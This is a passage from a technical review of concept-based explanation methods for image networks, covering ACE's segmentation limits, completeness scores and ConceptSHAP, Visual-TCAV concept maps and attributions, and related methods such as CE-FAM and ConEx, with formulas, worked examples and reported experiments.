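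Ghorbani and colleagues conceded to the reviewers that resizing could add noise in some settings. They cited earlier work in which ImageNet classifiers were fairly robust to changed proportions, and said their own experiments confirmed this for ACE. That answers the objection about proportions, but not the ones about the grey or the scale. They count the loss of scale as a success in one case, where ACE put two car windows in the same cluster although one was twice as big as the other. This would be a fault if the network used size as a clue.

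The grey may also affect the importance scores. According to the code's instructions, the user supplies folders of ordinary ImageNet photographs as the random sets. If the code uses these photographs whole, many of the segments have a grey surround that their counterexamples lack, and part of each CAV may represent the surround instead of the concept.

Fel and colleagues raise a different problem: each segment can belong to only one cluster. A piece of a zebra's mane is both striped and hairy, but k-means must assign it to one cluster or the other. The three rounds of segmentation help a little, since the same pixels can end up in a different cluster at each resolution. Zhang and colleagues note that membership is also all or nothing, so ACE loses information about how close a segment lies to the cluster's centre.

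ACE can also make the opposite error, splitting one concept into several. For one class, it returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts, all with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents them differently or whether ACE should have merged them. Three versions of "ocean" can push other concepts out of the top five, which affects any comparison of rankings.

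A more basic objection is that the network plays no part in segmenting the image. SLIC works from the pixels, and ACE uses the network's activations only to group the resulting segments. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) concludes that ACE explains image regions and not concepts inside the network, and it makes the same criticism of CONE-SHAP, a variant that replaces TCAV with Shapley values. This conclusion is a little too strong, since the grouping does use the network's activations. But a property without a region of its own, such as the distance between two wheels or the number of people in a scene, can't become a concept, however much the network relies on it. Ghorbani and colleagues accept that ACE covers only concepts that appear as groups of pixels.

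Changing the segmentation algorithm changes which concepts can be found. Grobrügge and colleagues replaced SLIC with the Segment Anything Model, a neural network that outlines the objects in a picture. According to *ConceptScope* (2025), the resulting concepts are mostly objects, large parts and backgrounds, such as "airplane tail" and "sky", while textures and colours tend to be missing. Two discovery methods could therefore find different concepts in the same network just because they segment the images differently.

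ACE also needs a network whose activations reflect visual similarity. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) applied ACE to networks trained on CIFAR-10 (very small photographs) and QuickDraw (simple drawings). The clusters had almost no consistency and mixed pieces of background with unrelated parts of objects. The researchers attributed this to the networks not having been trained on ImageNet and, for the drawings, to a segmentation algorithm that struggled with sparse grey lines. They also had to cut each image into only five segments, so the small images may have contributed to the failure.

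Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE sometimes returns incoherent or meaningless clusters on ImageNet too, but they report that none ranked among the top five concepts in any of the 100 classes. A user who reads only the top of the list is therefore unlikely to see them. Their lower ranking doesn't show that the network ignores what they contain, because a CAV trained on a mixture of unrelated segments is likely to be unstable and to score low for that reason alone. One reviewer objected that nobody can debug a model from badly extracted concepts, and Ghorbani and colleagues agreed that ACE should assist human experts rather than replace them.

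## Asking whether a set of concepts is enough (completeness and ConceptSHAP)

Ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores for a class and still leave most of the network's behaviour unexplained. Yeh, Kim and colleagues raise this objection to both TCAV and ACE in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). TCAV scores each concept separately, so finding that stripes, manes and hooves all raise the zebra logit doesn't show whether the network also relies on a fourth concept that nobody has tested. Yeh and colleagues add that a gradient-based score can miss concepts that matter only in combination, as when the output is the exclusive-or of two concepts.

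The completeness score measures how much of the network's accuracy above chance the whole set of concepts can recover on its own. A second score, ConceptSHAP, divides the completeness score among the concepts.

### Rebuilding the prediction from the concepts

The calculation starts from a layer whose activations are still arranged by position in the image. The fifth convolutional layer of VGG-16, an image network, has 512 activations at each position in a 7 × 7 grid. Yeh and colleagues take the dot product of the activations at each position with each concept direction, set small values to zero and rescale the rest. With five concepts, this gives 49 × 5 = 245 numbers in place of 25,088 activations. These numbers, called concept scores, measure how strongly each concept is present at each position, not how important it is.

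The rest of the network, h, expects 25,088 activations and can't process 245 concept scores. Yeh and colleagues therefore train a small neural network to turn the concept scores back into a full set of activations, which they feed to h without changing h itself. They call this learned map g, but it is written r below because g already stands for the first part of the network. The completeness score of the concepts c₁, …, c_m is

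η(c₁, …, c_m) = (max over r of P[h(r(u(x))) gives the right class] − a) / (P[h(g(x)) gives the right class] − a)

Here u(x) stands for the concept scores of input x, and a is the accuracy of random guessing. Suppose a network with 50 classes is right 90 per cent of the time, and the best map from the concept scores is right 79 per cent of the time. With 50 classes, a is 2 per cent, so completeness is (0.79 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 0.875. Without the correction for random guessing, concepts that carry no information would still score 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 in a two-class problem with the same network accuracy.

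Nobody can search all possible maps, so Yeh and colleagues train one with two layers and 500 hidden units. The reported score is therefore an estimate that depends on how well the training went.

The formula also compares predictions with the true labels rather than with the network's own output. If the network and the rebuilt version are each right on 90 per cent of the images but never get the same image wrong, completeness is 1 even though they disagree on a fifth of the images. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, argue for using the network's predictions instead. In their example, a model decides on loans, and whether an applicant later repaid is irrelevant to how much the applicant's profession influenced the model's decision.

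### Learning concepts that score well

Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to discover concepts. They start with m directions and adjust them together with the map r, so that the rebuilt network gives the right class a high probability. Accuracy itself changes in jumps, which makes it unsuitable for gradual adjustment, so they maximise the logarithm of that probability, plus a term R that favours interpretable concepts:

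log P[right class | h(r(u(x)))] + R

R = λ₁ · (1/mK) Σₖ Σ_{p∈Nₖ} φ(p)·cₖ − λ₂ · (1/m(m−1)) Σ_{j≠k} cⱼ·cₖ

Nₖ is the set of the K image patches whose activations φ(p) have the largest dot products with concept k. The first part of R is the average of these dot products. It rewards a concept for lying close to a tight group of patches, which a person can look at to name the concept. The second part is the average dot product between pairs of concepts, and it discourages the method from finding the same concept twice. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much interpretability counts relative to accuracy.

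Unlike ACE, this method runs each whole picture through the network and takes the activations at each position. It also learns one list of concepts for all classes, so "grass" can count towards several animals. But the user has more settings to choose. A NeurIPS reviewer of *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) asked about the design of the learned map and objected to the rule for picking a layer, which was to move back from the output until the user was happy. The reviewer found the reply convincing. The paper's appendix reports tests of different values of λ₁, λ₂ and the threshold for small values, but not of different designs for the map.

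### Dividing the credit

ConceptSHAP applies the Shapley value, which treats the concepts as players who join a team one at a time in random order. Each player's share is the average amount by which its arrival raises the team's result, here the completeness score. Written as a sum over every team T that doesn't include concept i, the share is

sᵢ = Σ_T [|T|! (m − |T| − 1)! / m!] · [η(T with cᵢ) − η(T)]

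where |T| is the number of concepts in the team. The factor in the first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of T have arrived before concept i.

Suppose concept 1 alone has a completeness of 0.6, concept 2 alone has 0.5, and the two together have 0.9. The concepts can be added in only two orders.

| Order of arrival | Concept 1 adds | Concept 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
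| 2, then 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average (ConceptSHAP) | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The shares add up to 0.9, while the separate scores add up to 1.1. The difference of 0.2 comes from information the two concepts share, and ConceptSHAP deducts half of it from each concept's score.

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the score that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the completeness of the whole set.
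- Symmetry: two concepts that add the same amount to every team get the same share.
- Dummy: a concept that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if two completeness scores are combined in a weighted sum, each concept's share is the same weighted sum of its two separate shares.

Because ConceptSHAP satisfies the additivity axiom, it can also be calculated for single classes. Yeh and colleagues calculate completeness on the images of one class at a time, and the class scores average to the overall score when weighted by class size.

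These axioms make the division fair for a given list of concepts, but a concept's share depends on what else is on the list. Adding an exact copy of concept 1 to the example above lowers concept 1's share from 0.5 to 0.27, and the copy also gets 0.27. Concept 2's share drops only to 0.37, so concept 2 now ranks first. Two ConceptSHAP rankings of the same network can therefore disagree just because one list contains a near-duplicate. A TCAV score, by contrast, doesn't depend on the other concepts unless the user chooses a relative CAV.

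TCAV and ConceptSHAP may also rank concepts differently, even when both are accurate, because they measure different things. Feng and colleagues relate TCAV to necessity, or how consistently the concept is present when the network predicts the class. They relate completeness to sufficiency, or how well the concept alone predicts the network's answer. Belonging to the cat family, for example, is necessary for being a Persian cat but not sufficient. Their proofs need strong assumptions. The proof for completeness covers a single yes-or-no concept, and the one for TCAV covers the average sensitivity at the last layer, not the share of positive signs.

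### Fifteen shapes, five of which matter

To test whether the method finds the right concepts, Yeh and colleagues built images from 15 shapes, such as crosses, in random colours and positions. Each shape had a 50 per cent chance of appearing in an image. The network had to answer 15 yes-or-no questions about each image, and the answers depended only on the first five shapes. One question was whether shape 3 was present, and others combined several shapes.

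Each discovery method had to return five concepts. For each concept, participants saw the ten closest image patches and chose the shape the patches had in common. The 20 participants, all graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning, each judged two methods, so eight people judged each method. Yeh and colleagues also calculated an alignment score without human judges, which measures how accurately the discovered directions predict whether each of the five shapes is present in an image. Guessing would give about 0.5.

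| Method | Correct shapes (of 5) | Answers matching the most common one (of 5) | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| ACE, with square patches | 3.0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |
| ACE, with its usual segments | 2.75 | 4.75 | not calculated |

PCA (principal component analysis) finds the directions along which the activations vary most. The other methods in the table sometimes returned the same shape twice, mixed two shapes in one concept, or picked a shape that didn't matter.

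In this experiment, participants agreed on what concepts showed even when those concepts were wrong. With ACE's usual segments, they gave the most common answer for 4.75 of the five concepts on average, but identified only 2.75 of the five relevant shapes. Eight people can easily agree that a set of patches shows a triangle even if the network doesn't use triangles. Measuring only agreement between people would have shown little difference between ACE and k-means.

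Yeh and colleagues designed this test, and it suits their method. The five shapes determine every answer, and their method is the only one that learns its directions by predicting those answers. PCA and k-means use only the activations, so they tend to pick out common shapes, whether or not those shapes affect the answer. ACE uses TCAV scores to choose among its clusters, but it was built to explain one class of photographs at a time. Every method was also given the correct number of concepts, which a user wouldn't know. The result is good evidence that the method can recover concepts under favourable conditions, but weaker evidence that ACE would do worse on photographs.

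### Grass, animal heads and film reviews

For photographs, Yeh and colleagues used Animals with Attributes, a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, and an Inception-V3 network with 90 per cent accuracy. They learned 70 concepts and removed near-duplicates, which left 53. Removing them matters because ConceptSHAP splits credit between copies. Fifty-three concepts have about nine quadrillion subsets, so Yeh and colleagues estimated each concept's share of the credit by regression instead of calculating it exactly.

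Several concepts were shared between classes. One showed grass and was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Another showed an oval head with large round eyes and was important for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. The method achieved higher completeness than PCA, k-means or ACE, which is expected because it is the only one of the four that maximises completeness.

Yeh and colleagues' published examples show the highest-ranked concepts for each class, but leave out those whose matching patches don't resemble the concept closely enough. A concept could therefore have a high ConceptSHAP value and be missing because its patches don't form a clear group. They say that a high completeness score with incoherent concepts may mean that the network relies on something people would find hard to understand, so the omitted concepts could be the most informative. They also didn't test whether people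 could recognise the animal concepts, as a NeurIPS reviewer pointed out.

The other experiment used film reviews from IMDB. The network estimated the probability that a review was positive, with an accuracy of 90 per cent. The method treated every run of ten words as a "patch" and found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97. If chance accuracy is 50 per cent, the four concepts alone were enough to classify about 89 per cent of reviews correctly.

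### One paper, two rankings

Yeh and colleagues also checked the four concepts by changing the input. For each concept, they randomly picked five of the 500 closest word sequences and added them to the end of a review. They did this for every review in the test set and recorded the average prediction, which had been 0.516 before the change.

| Concept | Typical content | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction after adding text | Change |
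|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open condemnation ("worst", "awful") | 0.280 | 0.103 | −0.413 |
| 2 | Milder complaints ("not", "too") | 0.306 | 0.364 | −0.152 |
| 3 | Remarks about plot and characters | 0.174 | 0.594 | +0.078 |
| 4 | Strong praise ("excellent", "perfect") | 0.141 | 0.678 | +0.162 |

Every change is in the expected direction, so the concepts are clearly related to the predictions. But the two rankings don't match. Concept 2 has the highest ConceptSHAP value, yet text from concept 1 changes the prediction almost three times as much. Concept 4 ranks last by ConceptSHAP but second by its effect on the prediction. Spearman's coefficient between the ConceptSHAP values and the sizes of the changes is exactly 0. Four concepts are too few to conclude much from the coefficient, but the mismatch can't come from different concept directions, because both measures use the same four directions.

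Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 may detect mildly negative reviews that concept 1 can't account for. This is plausible because completeness counts how many reviews are classified correctly and ignores how far they are from the decision boundary. Suppose four out of ten negative reviews contain open condemnation and the other six contain only mild complaints. Detecting complaints then helps with more reviews, even though a single condemning phrase affects the prediction much more.

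The positive concepts also fit this explanation, though the paper doesn't mention this. Concept 3 is milder than concept 4 and moves the prediction less, but it has a higher ConceptSHAP value. Because the same pattern appears twice, it is less likely to be an accident.

The differences in ConceptSHAP are small, however. Concept 2 is ahead of concept 1 by 0.026, and concept 3 is ahead of concept 4 by 0.033. By the efficiency axiom, the four values should add up to the completeness score of 0.97, but they add up to 0.901, a gap of 0.069. This gap is larger than either difference, and Yeh and colleagues neither explain it nor give error bars. Four concepts have only 16 possible combinations, so they could have calculated the values exactly. Until somebody does, the order of concepts 1 and 2 is uncertain, and the difference between them may need less explanation than Yeh and colleagues assume.

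A direct test of the explanation would be to remove concept 2 from the set and measure how much accuracy falls on negative reviews that contain no open condemnation. The paper doesn't report this test, or the completeness of any smaller subset of the four concepts.

The other ranking also has a weakness, which is that the paper contains no control in which the added words are random. A NeurIPS reviewer asked for one, since about 50 disconnected words at the end of a review might affect the prediction whatever they mean, but later marked the point as addressed. If random words lowered the average prediction to 0.45, for instance, concept 2's effect would shrink to about −0.09 and concept 4's would grow to about +0.23. Such a shift couldn't explain concept 1's large effect, though.

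Even with exact shares and a control, the two rankings could differ. Adding text measures how strongly the network responds to a concept when it appears, while ConceptSHAP measures how much the concept helps to classify a collection of reviews, which also depends on how common the concept is. Someone who wants to know which phrases could manipulate the network needs the first measurement.

### What the learned map can hide

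The main weakness of completeness is the learned map r. A layer may contain information about stripes that the zebra logit doesn't use. The map could still learn that strong stripes usually mean "zebra" and produce activations that h classifies as a zebra, even if those activations have little to do with how the network normally recognises one. The concept would then get a high completeness score for information the network doesn't use. Keeping h fixed doesn't prevent this, because r can learn to produce activations that suit h.

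Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar partly concede the point in their later review, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*. They note that even the scores for a random direction help predict the label, although the direction may play no causal role in the network's prediction. They also compare the completeness score to retraining part of the model.

A version of the completeness score was among the measures that failed Kumar and Ahuja's test with random concepts. They used a ResNet50 trained to recognise 101 object categories. At the network's last layer, each class has its own direction, given by the weights that produce its logit, so these directions are a perfect explanation of the layer. Yet the rebuilt network chose the same class as the original for only 9 per cent of the images when it used these directions, compared with 97.6 per cent when it used random ones.

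The test differs slightly from the original completeness score. Kumar and Ahuja gave the map one concept score at a time, a separate one for each class, whereas Yeh and colleagues give it all the scores together. The 9 per cent also suggests that training failed, because a map that uses the network's own weights should reproduce the logits. With random directions, the map got the top class right, but its logits were off by an average of 168, compared with about 2 for the real directions. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the map to match the logits instead, agreement was about 6 per cent for both sets of directions. The experiment shows that a trained map can give a meaningless explanation a higher score than a perfect one, and that accuracy on the top class can conceal large errors in the logits. It doesn't show that random concepts always look complete.

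They also make an objection that doesn't depend on this experiment. A person who reads a list of concepts has to work out how they lead to the prediction, and nobody can compute a neural network with 500 hidden units in their head. A set of concepts may therefore be complete for the map and still leave the reader with little idea of how the network reached its answer.

Something similar happens in concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts and then predict the class from those concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that under some training settings, a model with an incomplete list of concepts classifies about as accurately as one with a complete list. The predicted concepts carry extra information about the class, known as leakage, which makes up for the missing concepts. In those settings, accuracy alone doesn't show whether the list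 is complete.

There is also evidence that the problem is limited. When Yeh and colleagues removed the completeness term from their objective, the resulting concepts were much less complete, so in their experiments the map couldn't recover the accuracy from just any set of directions. Kůr and colleagues compared a fixed way of rebuilding the activations with trained prediction rules that could use the concepts in any way. On ResNet50, the trained rules reduced the error by at most about 9 per cent. Their study used concepts from other discovery methods in the last layers, where little computation remains, so a flexible map may gain more in earlier layers.

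Vielhaben and colleagues avoid the learned map altogether. Their completeness score applies to the last hidden layer, where each class has a list of weights w, and it measures how much of w lies in the directions that the concepts cover:

η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

Here w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to all the concepts. For example, a network might have two activations in that layer, weights w = (2, −1) for the class zebra, and a stripes direction of (0.71, 0.71). The squared length of w is 5, and the part of w along the stripes direction has a squared length of 0.5, so the stripes concept alone has a completeness of 0.1. A concept perpendicular to w would have a completeness of 0, no matter how well it predicted the label.

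Unlike the score that uses the learned map, this one can't give credit for information that doesn't affect the class logit. But it works only if every step after the layer is linear, so it can't replace Yeh and colleagues' score in the middle of a network. It also doesn't account for the activations. A direction with a large weight counts in full even if the activations hardly vary along it across images, in which case it does little to distinguish one prediction from another.

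## Showing where a concept is and how much it adds to one prediction (Visual-TCAV and concept maps)

TCAV, ACE and ConceptSHAP score a concept for a class or a whole dataset, so they can't explain why a network labelled a particular ox "dalmatian". A high TCAV score for "spotted" wouldn't show whether the network detected spots on this animal or how much they added to the prediction. TCAV does compute a sensitivity for each picture, but that is a rate of change and doesn't measure how much the concept added. These methods also don't show where the concept is in the picture, which makes it hard to check whether a high score comes from spots or from something else that the example pictures share.

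De Santis, Campi and colleagues discuss the ox in *Visual-TCAV*. Their method, also called Visual-TCAV, produces a concept map, which marks where the picture matches the concept, and a concept attribution, which estimates how much of the class score comes from the concept. By that estimate, "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score.

### One weight per channel

Visual-TCAV works on convolutional layers, where the activations form a stack of small grids, one per channel. The last convolutional layer of ResNet50 has 2,048 grids of 7 × 7 positions.

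The CAV is the average activations of the concept examples minus those of the negative examples, which are usually random pictures. De Santis and colleagues chose this difference of means because Martin had found it more consistent than a trained classifier. The CAV has an entry for every position in every channel. But stripes can be anywhere in an example picture, so the method averages each channel's entries over the grid. This gives the pooled CAV, which has one weight pₖ for each channel k. A channel has a large weight if it is much more active on striped pictures than on random ones.

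The concept map M is then a weighted sum of the grids Aₖ of the picture under study, with negative values set to zero:

M = max(0, Σₖ pₖ Aₖ)

The raw values have no natural scale, so the method takes one from the probe set. It computes a map for every concept example and summarises each map by its contraharmonic mean, which is the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values. This mean gives more weight to larger values. For the values 0, 0, 1 and 3, it is 2.5, while the ordinary mean is 1. The median over the concept examples becomes the top of the scale, and the same calculation on the negative examples gives the bottom. The method clips values to this range and rescales them to run from 0 to 1.

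This step keeps the map dark when the concept is absent. De Santis and colleagues tested it with small printed letters as concepts. On pictures without the letter, the average map value was 0.003 for "C" and 0.001 for "T". When they instead stretched each map between its own lowest and highest values, the averages rose to 0.44 and 0.27, because stretching makes the highest value in every map bright, even if the picture doesn't show the concept.

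### A match is not yet a reason

Grad-CAM, the heatmap method, uses the same formula, but its weights are the gradients of a class logit averaged over the grid. The concept map takes its weights from the CAV, so it doesn't depend on a class. For a given picture, the map for stripes is the same for "zebra" and "truck". It shows where the activations match the concept direction, including on stripes that the network detects but doesn't use to predict the class.

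The location is also approximate, because each position in a deep layer responds to a large part of the picture. De Santis and colleagues found that earlier layers gave finer maps of the pews in a church but didn't recognise concepts such as "car" well. A user who wants a sharp outline may therefore have to use a layer that recognises the concept poorly.

### From a map to an amount

To estimate how much each activation contributes to a class, Visual-TCAV uses Integrated Gradients. Kim and colleagues had used this method on pixels to make heatmaps, but here it starts from a layer's activations. It moves all of them in a straight line from zero to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way. For the activation aᵢ and the logit of class k, the attribution is

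IGᵢ = aᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂hₖ(αa)/∂aᵢ dα

Here a is the full list of activations, hₖ is the rest of the network up to the logit, and α is the fraction of the path covered so far. A computer approximates the integral by adding up the gradient at 300 points.

The average matters because a logit can stop responding to a concept that has already raised it. Suppose a logit rises by 1 for each unit of one activation until the activation reaches 2, and then stays flat. If the activation is 5, the gradient there is zero, and a sensitivity computed from it would also be zero. Along the path from 0 to 5, however, the gradient is 1 for the first 40 per cent and 0 after that, so it averages 0.4. The attribution is 5 × 0.4 = 2, which is the amount the activation added to the logit.

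With many activations, the attributions always sum to the total change in the logit:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = hₖ(a) − hₖ(0)

This follows from the chain rule. At each point on the path, the logit changes at a rate equal to the sum of each aᵢ multiplied by its gradient, and integrating this rate along the path gives the total change. Researchers call this property completeness, but it is unrelated to Yeh and colleagues' completeness score.

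The concept attribution keeps the part of this total that belongs to the concept's channels, in the places where the map is bright:

Attribution = Σ over positions of M · Σₖ pₖ IGₖ

In this formula, M is the scaled map. The method also sets negative channel weights to zero and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1. In an invented case with three channels and three positions, the pooled CAV for stripes is (0.6, 0.3, −0.4), so the rescaled weights are (1, 0.5, 0). The map's scale runs from 0.4 to 2.4.

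| Position | Activations | Raw map | Scaled map | Attributions to zebra | Weighted sum | Credit to stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flank | 5, 2, 0 | 3.6 | 1 | 0.40, 0.10, 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Head | 2, 2, 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Grass | 0, 1, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

The attribution for stripes is 0.575 out of a total of 1. For a whole class, De Santis and colleagues average the attribution over 200 pictures. If a concept appears only occasionally, they use only pictures that contain it, so that the result, unlike a ConceptSHAP value, doesn't depend on how common the concept is.

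### What the scaling discards

The attributions in the table add up to 1 because the method rescales them. For a network with more than two classes, it sets all negative attributions to zero, then scales the rest so that they total 1 for the class whose logit rose most from the zero baseline and less for the other classes.

This makes the numbers easier to read, but they no longer sum to the change in the logit. Suppose the positive attributions for a class add up to 12 and the negative ones to −4, so the logit rises by 8. The method drops the −4 and scales the 12 to 1. If a concept's channels contribute +6 in some places and −4 in others, it gets credit for half the total, although its net effect was a quarter of the change. The figure for the spots on the ox is therefore a share of the evidence in favour of "dalmatian", with the evidence against it left out. De Santis and colleagues list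 the missing negative attributions as a limitation. (In a network with only two classes, they use the negative part as evidence for the other class.)

They also warn that the attributions of different concepts are not additive, because concepts can overlap or contain one another. If a user added the concept "zebra skin" to the example above, with the same pooled CAV and map as stripes, it would also get 0.575. The two attributions would then sum to 1.15, more than the total to be attributed. ConceptSHAP avoids this double counting, but Visual-TCAV's attribution for stripes stays the same whatever other concepts the user tries.

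The zero baseline is another choice, since no real picture sets all activations to zero. De Santis and colleagues replaced it with the average activations of random pictures, and then with random noise, for five concept-class pairs in three networks. The ranking of pictures by attribution barely changed, with average rank correlations between 0.97 and 0.99. All five concepts were closely tied to their class, such as "striped" for zebra and "waffled" for waffle iron, so the test provides little evidence about concepts weakly tied to a class.

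### Letters that give the answer away

To compare the attributions with a known answer, De Santis and colleagues adapted Kim and colleagues' caption experiment. They kept the three classes (zebra, taxi and cucumber) but replaced the captions with tags, each a letter in a coloured square placed at random in the picture. The letter was "Z" for zebras, "T" for taxis and "C" for cucumbers. They trained five small networks, each with six convolutional layers, on data in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the pictures had a tag.

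They then gave each network 200 pictures per class with the wrong tag. Taxis carried a "Z", cucumbers a "T" and zebras a "C". If a network still classified most of them correctly, its predictions depended more on the object than on the tag. This test is more direct than Kim and colleagues' test on pictures without captions, because the object and the tag now indicate different classes and the network's prediction can match only one of them.

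As the share of tagged training pictures rose, accuracy on the misleading pictures fell. It fell fastest for cucumbers, most of which the networks classified as taxis. The attributions for the cucumber and the "T" closely matched the accuracy curve. The attribution for the zebra rose and fell with accuracy, while the attribution for the "C" moved in the opposite direction.

TCAV agreed at the two extremes. In the network trained without tags, it showed high sensitivity to the objects and none to the tags, and in the network trained only on tagged pictures, it picked out the "T" and the "C" but not the "Z". But the objects had very similar TCAV scores in all the networks except the last, even though their importance varied a great deal. The "C" had almost the same score in the networks trained with 25, 75 and 100 per cent of tags, while accuracy on zebras with a "C" declined. The two methods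 thus disagree mainly about how much a concept's importance changes between networks.

This weakness is expected of a method that counts signs, but TCAV's scores were not necessarily wrong. On pictures without tags, the first four networks were right between 95.2 and 96.5 per cent of the time, and the fifth only 36.2 per cent. Four of the five had therefore learned to recognise the objects, and a score that measures only whether the object raises the logit should be about the same in all four. The test with misleading tags measures which of two clues has more influence when they conflict, and that depends on the size of each effect. The evidence is also limited to five networks and three classes, and the match between attribution and accuracy is based on the shapes of the curves.

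The zebra results show that Visual-TCAV can't reveal when a network relies on the absence of a concept. The network trained only on tagged pictures made little use of the "Z" and called any picture "zebra" if it contained neither a "C" nor a "T". Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" an attribution of almost zero, which would stop a user from believing that the letter mattered. But a map can't show where a missing letter is, and the method discards negative attributions. Those of "C" and "T" towards "zebra" could have revealed the rule.

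De Santis and colleagues also tested whether a reader could get the right answer from the explanations, with the language model GPT-5 as the reader instead of people. They used 60 pictures of cucumbers and taxis and the two networks at the extremes, where the answer was clearest. When asked whether the object or the tag mattered more, GPT-5 was right 98 per cent of the time with Visual-TCAV, 72 per cent with Grad-CAM and 66 per cent with Integrated Gradients on pixels. As in Kim and colleagues' study with human workers, the comparison favours the concept method, which supplied a separate map and number for the object and for the tag.

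### Removing the concept from the activations

The small networks with tags are very different from a classifier with 1,000 classes, so De Santis and colleagues ran another test on full-sized networks. At each position, they measured how far the activations extend along the pooled CAV, compared this with the average for the negative pictures, and subtracted the excess in ten steps, recording the class logit at each step. If the attributions are right, removing the concept with the highest attribution should lower the logit most.

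They did this for 49 concept-class pairs, with 200 pictures for each. The table shows the average amount of the logit that the concept accounts for along the way, grouped by the concept's rank.

| Network | Highest attribution | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 4.23 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| InceptionV3 | 2.16 | 1.12 | 0.27 |
| VGG16 | 1.50 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| ResNet50V2 trained on faces | 2.23 | −0.07 | (two concepts only) |

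Within each class, ranking the concepts by attribution gave the same order as ranking them by measured effect, except in InceptionV3, where the average rank correlation was 0.75. This is the only evidence for the method that compares the explanation with a change in a large network's output. But each class has only two or three concepts, so the orders could easily match by chance, and the aggregate effects in the table are more convincing than the correlations.

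The test also uses the same concept direction as the method, so a confounded probe set affects both. If the "lipstick" examples also differ from the negative pictures in eye make-up, subtracting the pooled CAV will remove some of both features, and the measured effect may confirm an attribution that combines the two.

### Covering the picture to find the concept

Mapping a CAV back onto the picture predates Visual-TCAV. In *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020) looked for the part of the picture that makes the concept classifier respond. In one version, they slid a black patch of 30 × 30 pixels across the picture in steps of 10 pixels and recorded how the concept score changed. In another, they kept the 10% of activations with the largest CAV weights and took their gradients with respect to the pixels.

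Lucieri and colleagues tested both on drawings that imitate skin lesions. Each drawing had a large shape with smaller, partly transparent shapes inside it. Combinations of the small shapes determined the class, so a hexagon with a star, for example, meant class 1. A computer had placed the shapes, so the researchers knew where each concept was. They compared the brightest 2 per cent of each map with a circle drawn around the correct shape.

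In the network with the best maps, the moving patch found 68 per cent of the circled area on average over ten concepts, while the two gradient versions found 38 and 36 per cent. The area shared by the map and the circle was at most 26 per cent of the area covered by either. This overlap is low partly because the marked area is the same size for a small star and a large hexagon. The test also used only drawings that contained the concept, so it couldn't detect maps that light up when the concept is absent, a fault that Visual-TCAV's scaling is meant to prevent.

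The maps were best in SE-ResNeXt-50, the most complex of the three networks, and Lucieri and colleagues took this as a sign that it represented the concepts best. But the concept classifiers were least accurate in that network, at 73 per cent, compared with 86 per cent in the simplest one. A network can apparently produce better maps but less accurate concept classifiers, so a good map is not enough to show that a layer encodes a concept well.

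On photographs of faces, the map for "sideburns" marked beards in general, never sideburns specifically, so the concept's direction did not match its name. The network had been trained to tell men from women, and the difference between sideburns and beards hardly matters for that task. TCAV and Visual-TCAV would both compute a score for such a direction, but the user would need the map to see that the score is for beards.

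These maps showed where a concept was, but not how much it contributed to the class prediction. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) does both without collecting concept examples. It trains a small added network to imitate CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text, so that a user can type in a concept. It makes a map by weighting channels with the gradient of the concept score, and measures the concept's contribution by how much the class probability falls when the concept's most important channels are masked. On a dataset with labelled objects, parts, colours and materials, its maps for ResNet50 scored 0.154 on a measure of how much of a map's brightness falls inside the labelled region, against 0.146 for a method that represents each concept by a single channel. CE-FAM did clearly better on whole objects (0.233 against 0.197), but the single-channel method did better on materials.

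### CAVs from automatically outlined parts (ConEx)

Visual-TCAV needs someone to collect example pictures, and it computes the CAV from whole pictures, including their backgrounds. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) replaces both steps. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation model outlines them in the photographs. ConEx keeps attributes that appear in at least 15 per cent of a class's pictures and together cover enough of the object. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet.

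The CAV for a beak is the average activations of 100 outlined beaks minus the average activations of 100 segments showing other concepts. Elisha and colleagues pass each outline through the network along with the picture and, at each layer, keep only the activations that come from inside it, whereas ACE surrounds the segments with grey. They then compute the channel weights and the concept map much as Visual-TCAV does.

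ConEx computes the importance of each position with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network, instead of Integrated Gradients. It also blanks out each concept's region in the picture, measures the relative fall in the class probability, and uses that fall to weight the concept in a combined map for the class. Visual-TCAV estimates a concept's effect from gradients alone.

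They evaluated the combined map mainly by insertion and deletion. Insertion reveals the most important pixels first and records how quickly the class probability rises, so a high score is good. Deletion removes those pixels first and records how quickly the probability falls, so a low score is good. On ImageNet with ResNet50, ConEx scored 59.11 for insertion and 8.49 for deletion, against 58.03 and 9.53 for the best pixel method, and it led on every network and dataset in the main comparison. Its lead in deletion is less surprising because ConEx has already blanked out regions of the same picture and given more weight to those that lowered the probability most, which is close to what the test rewards.

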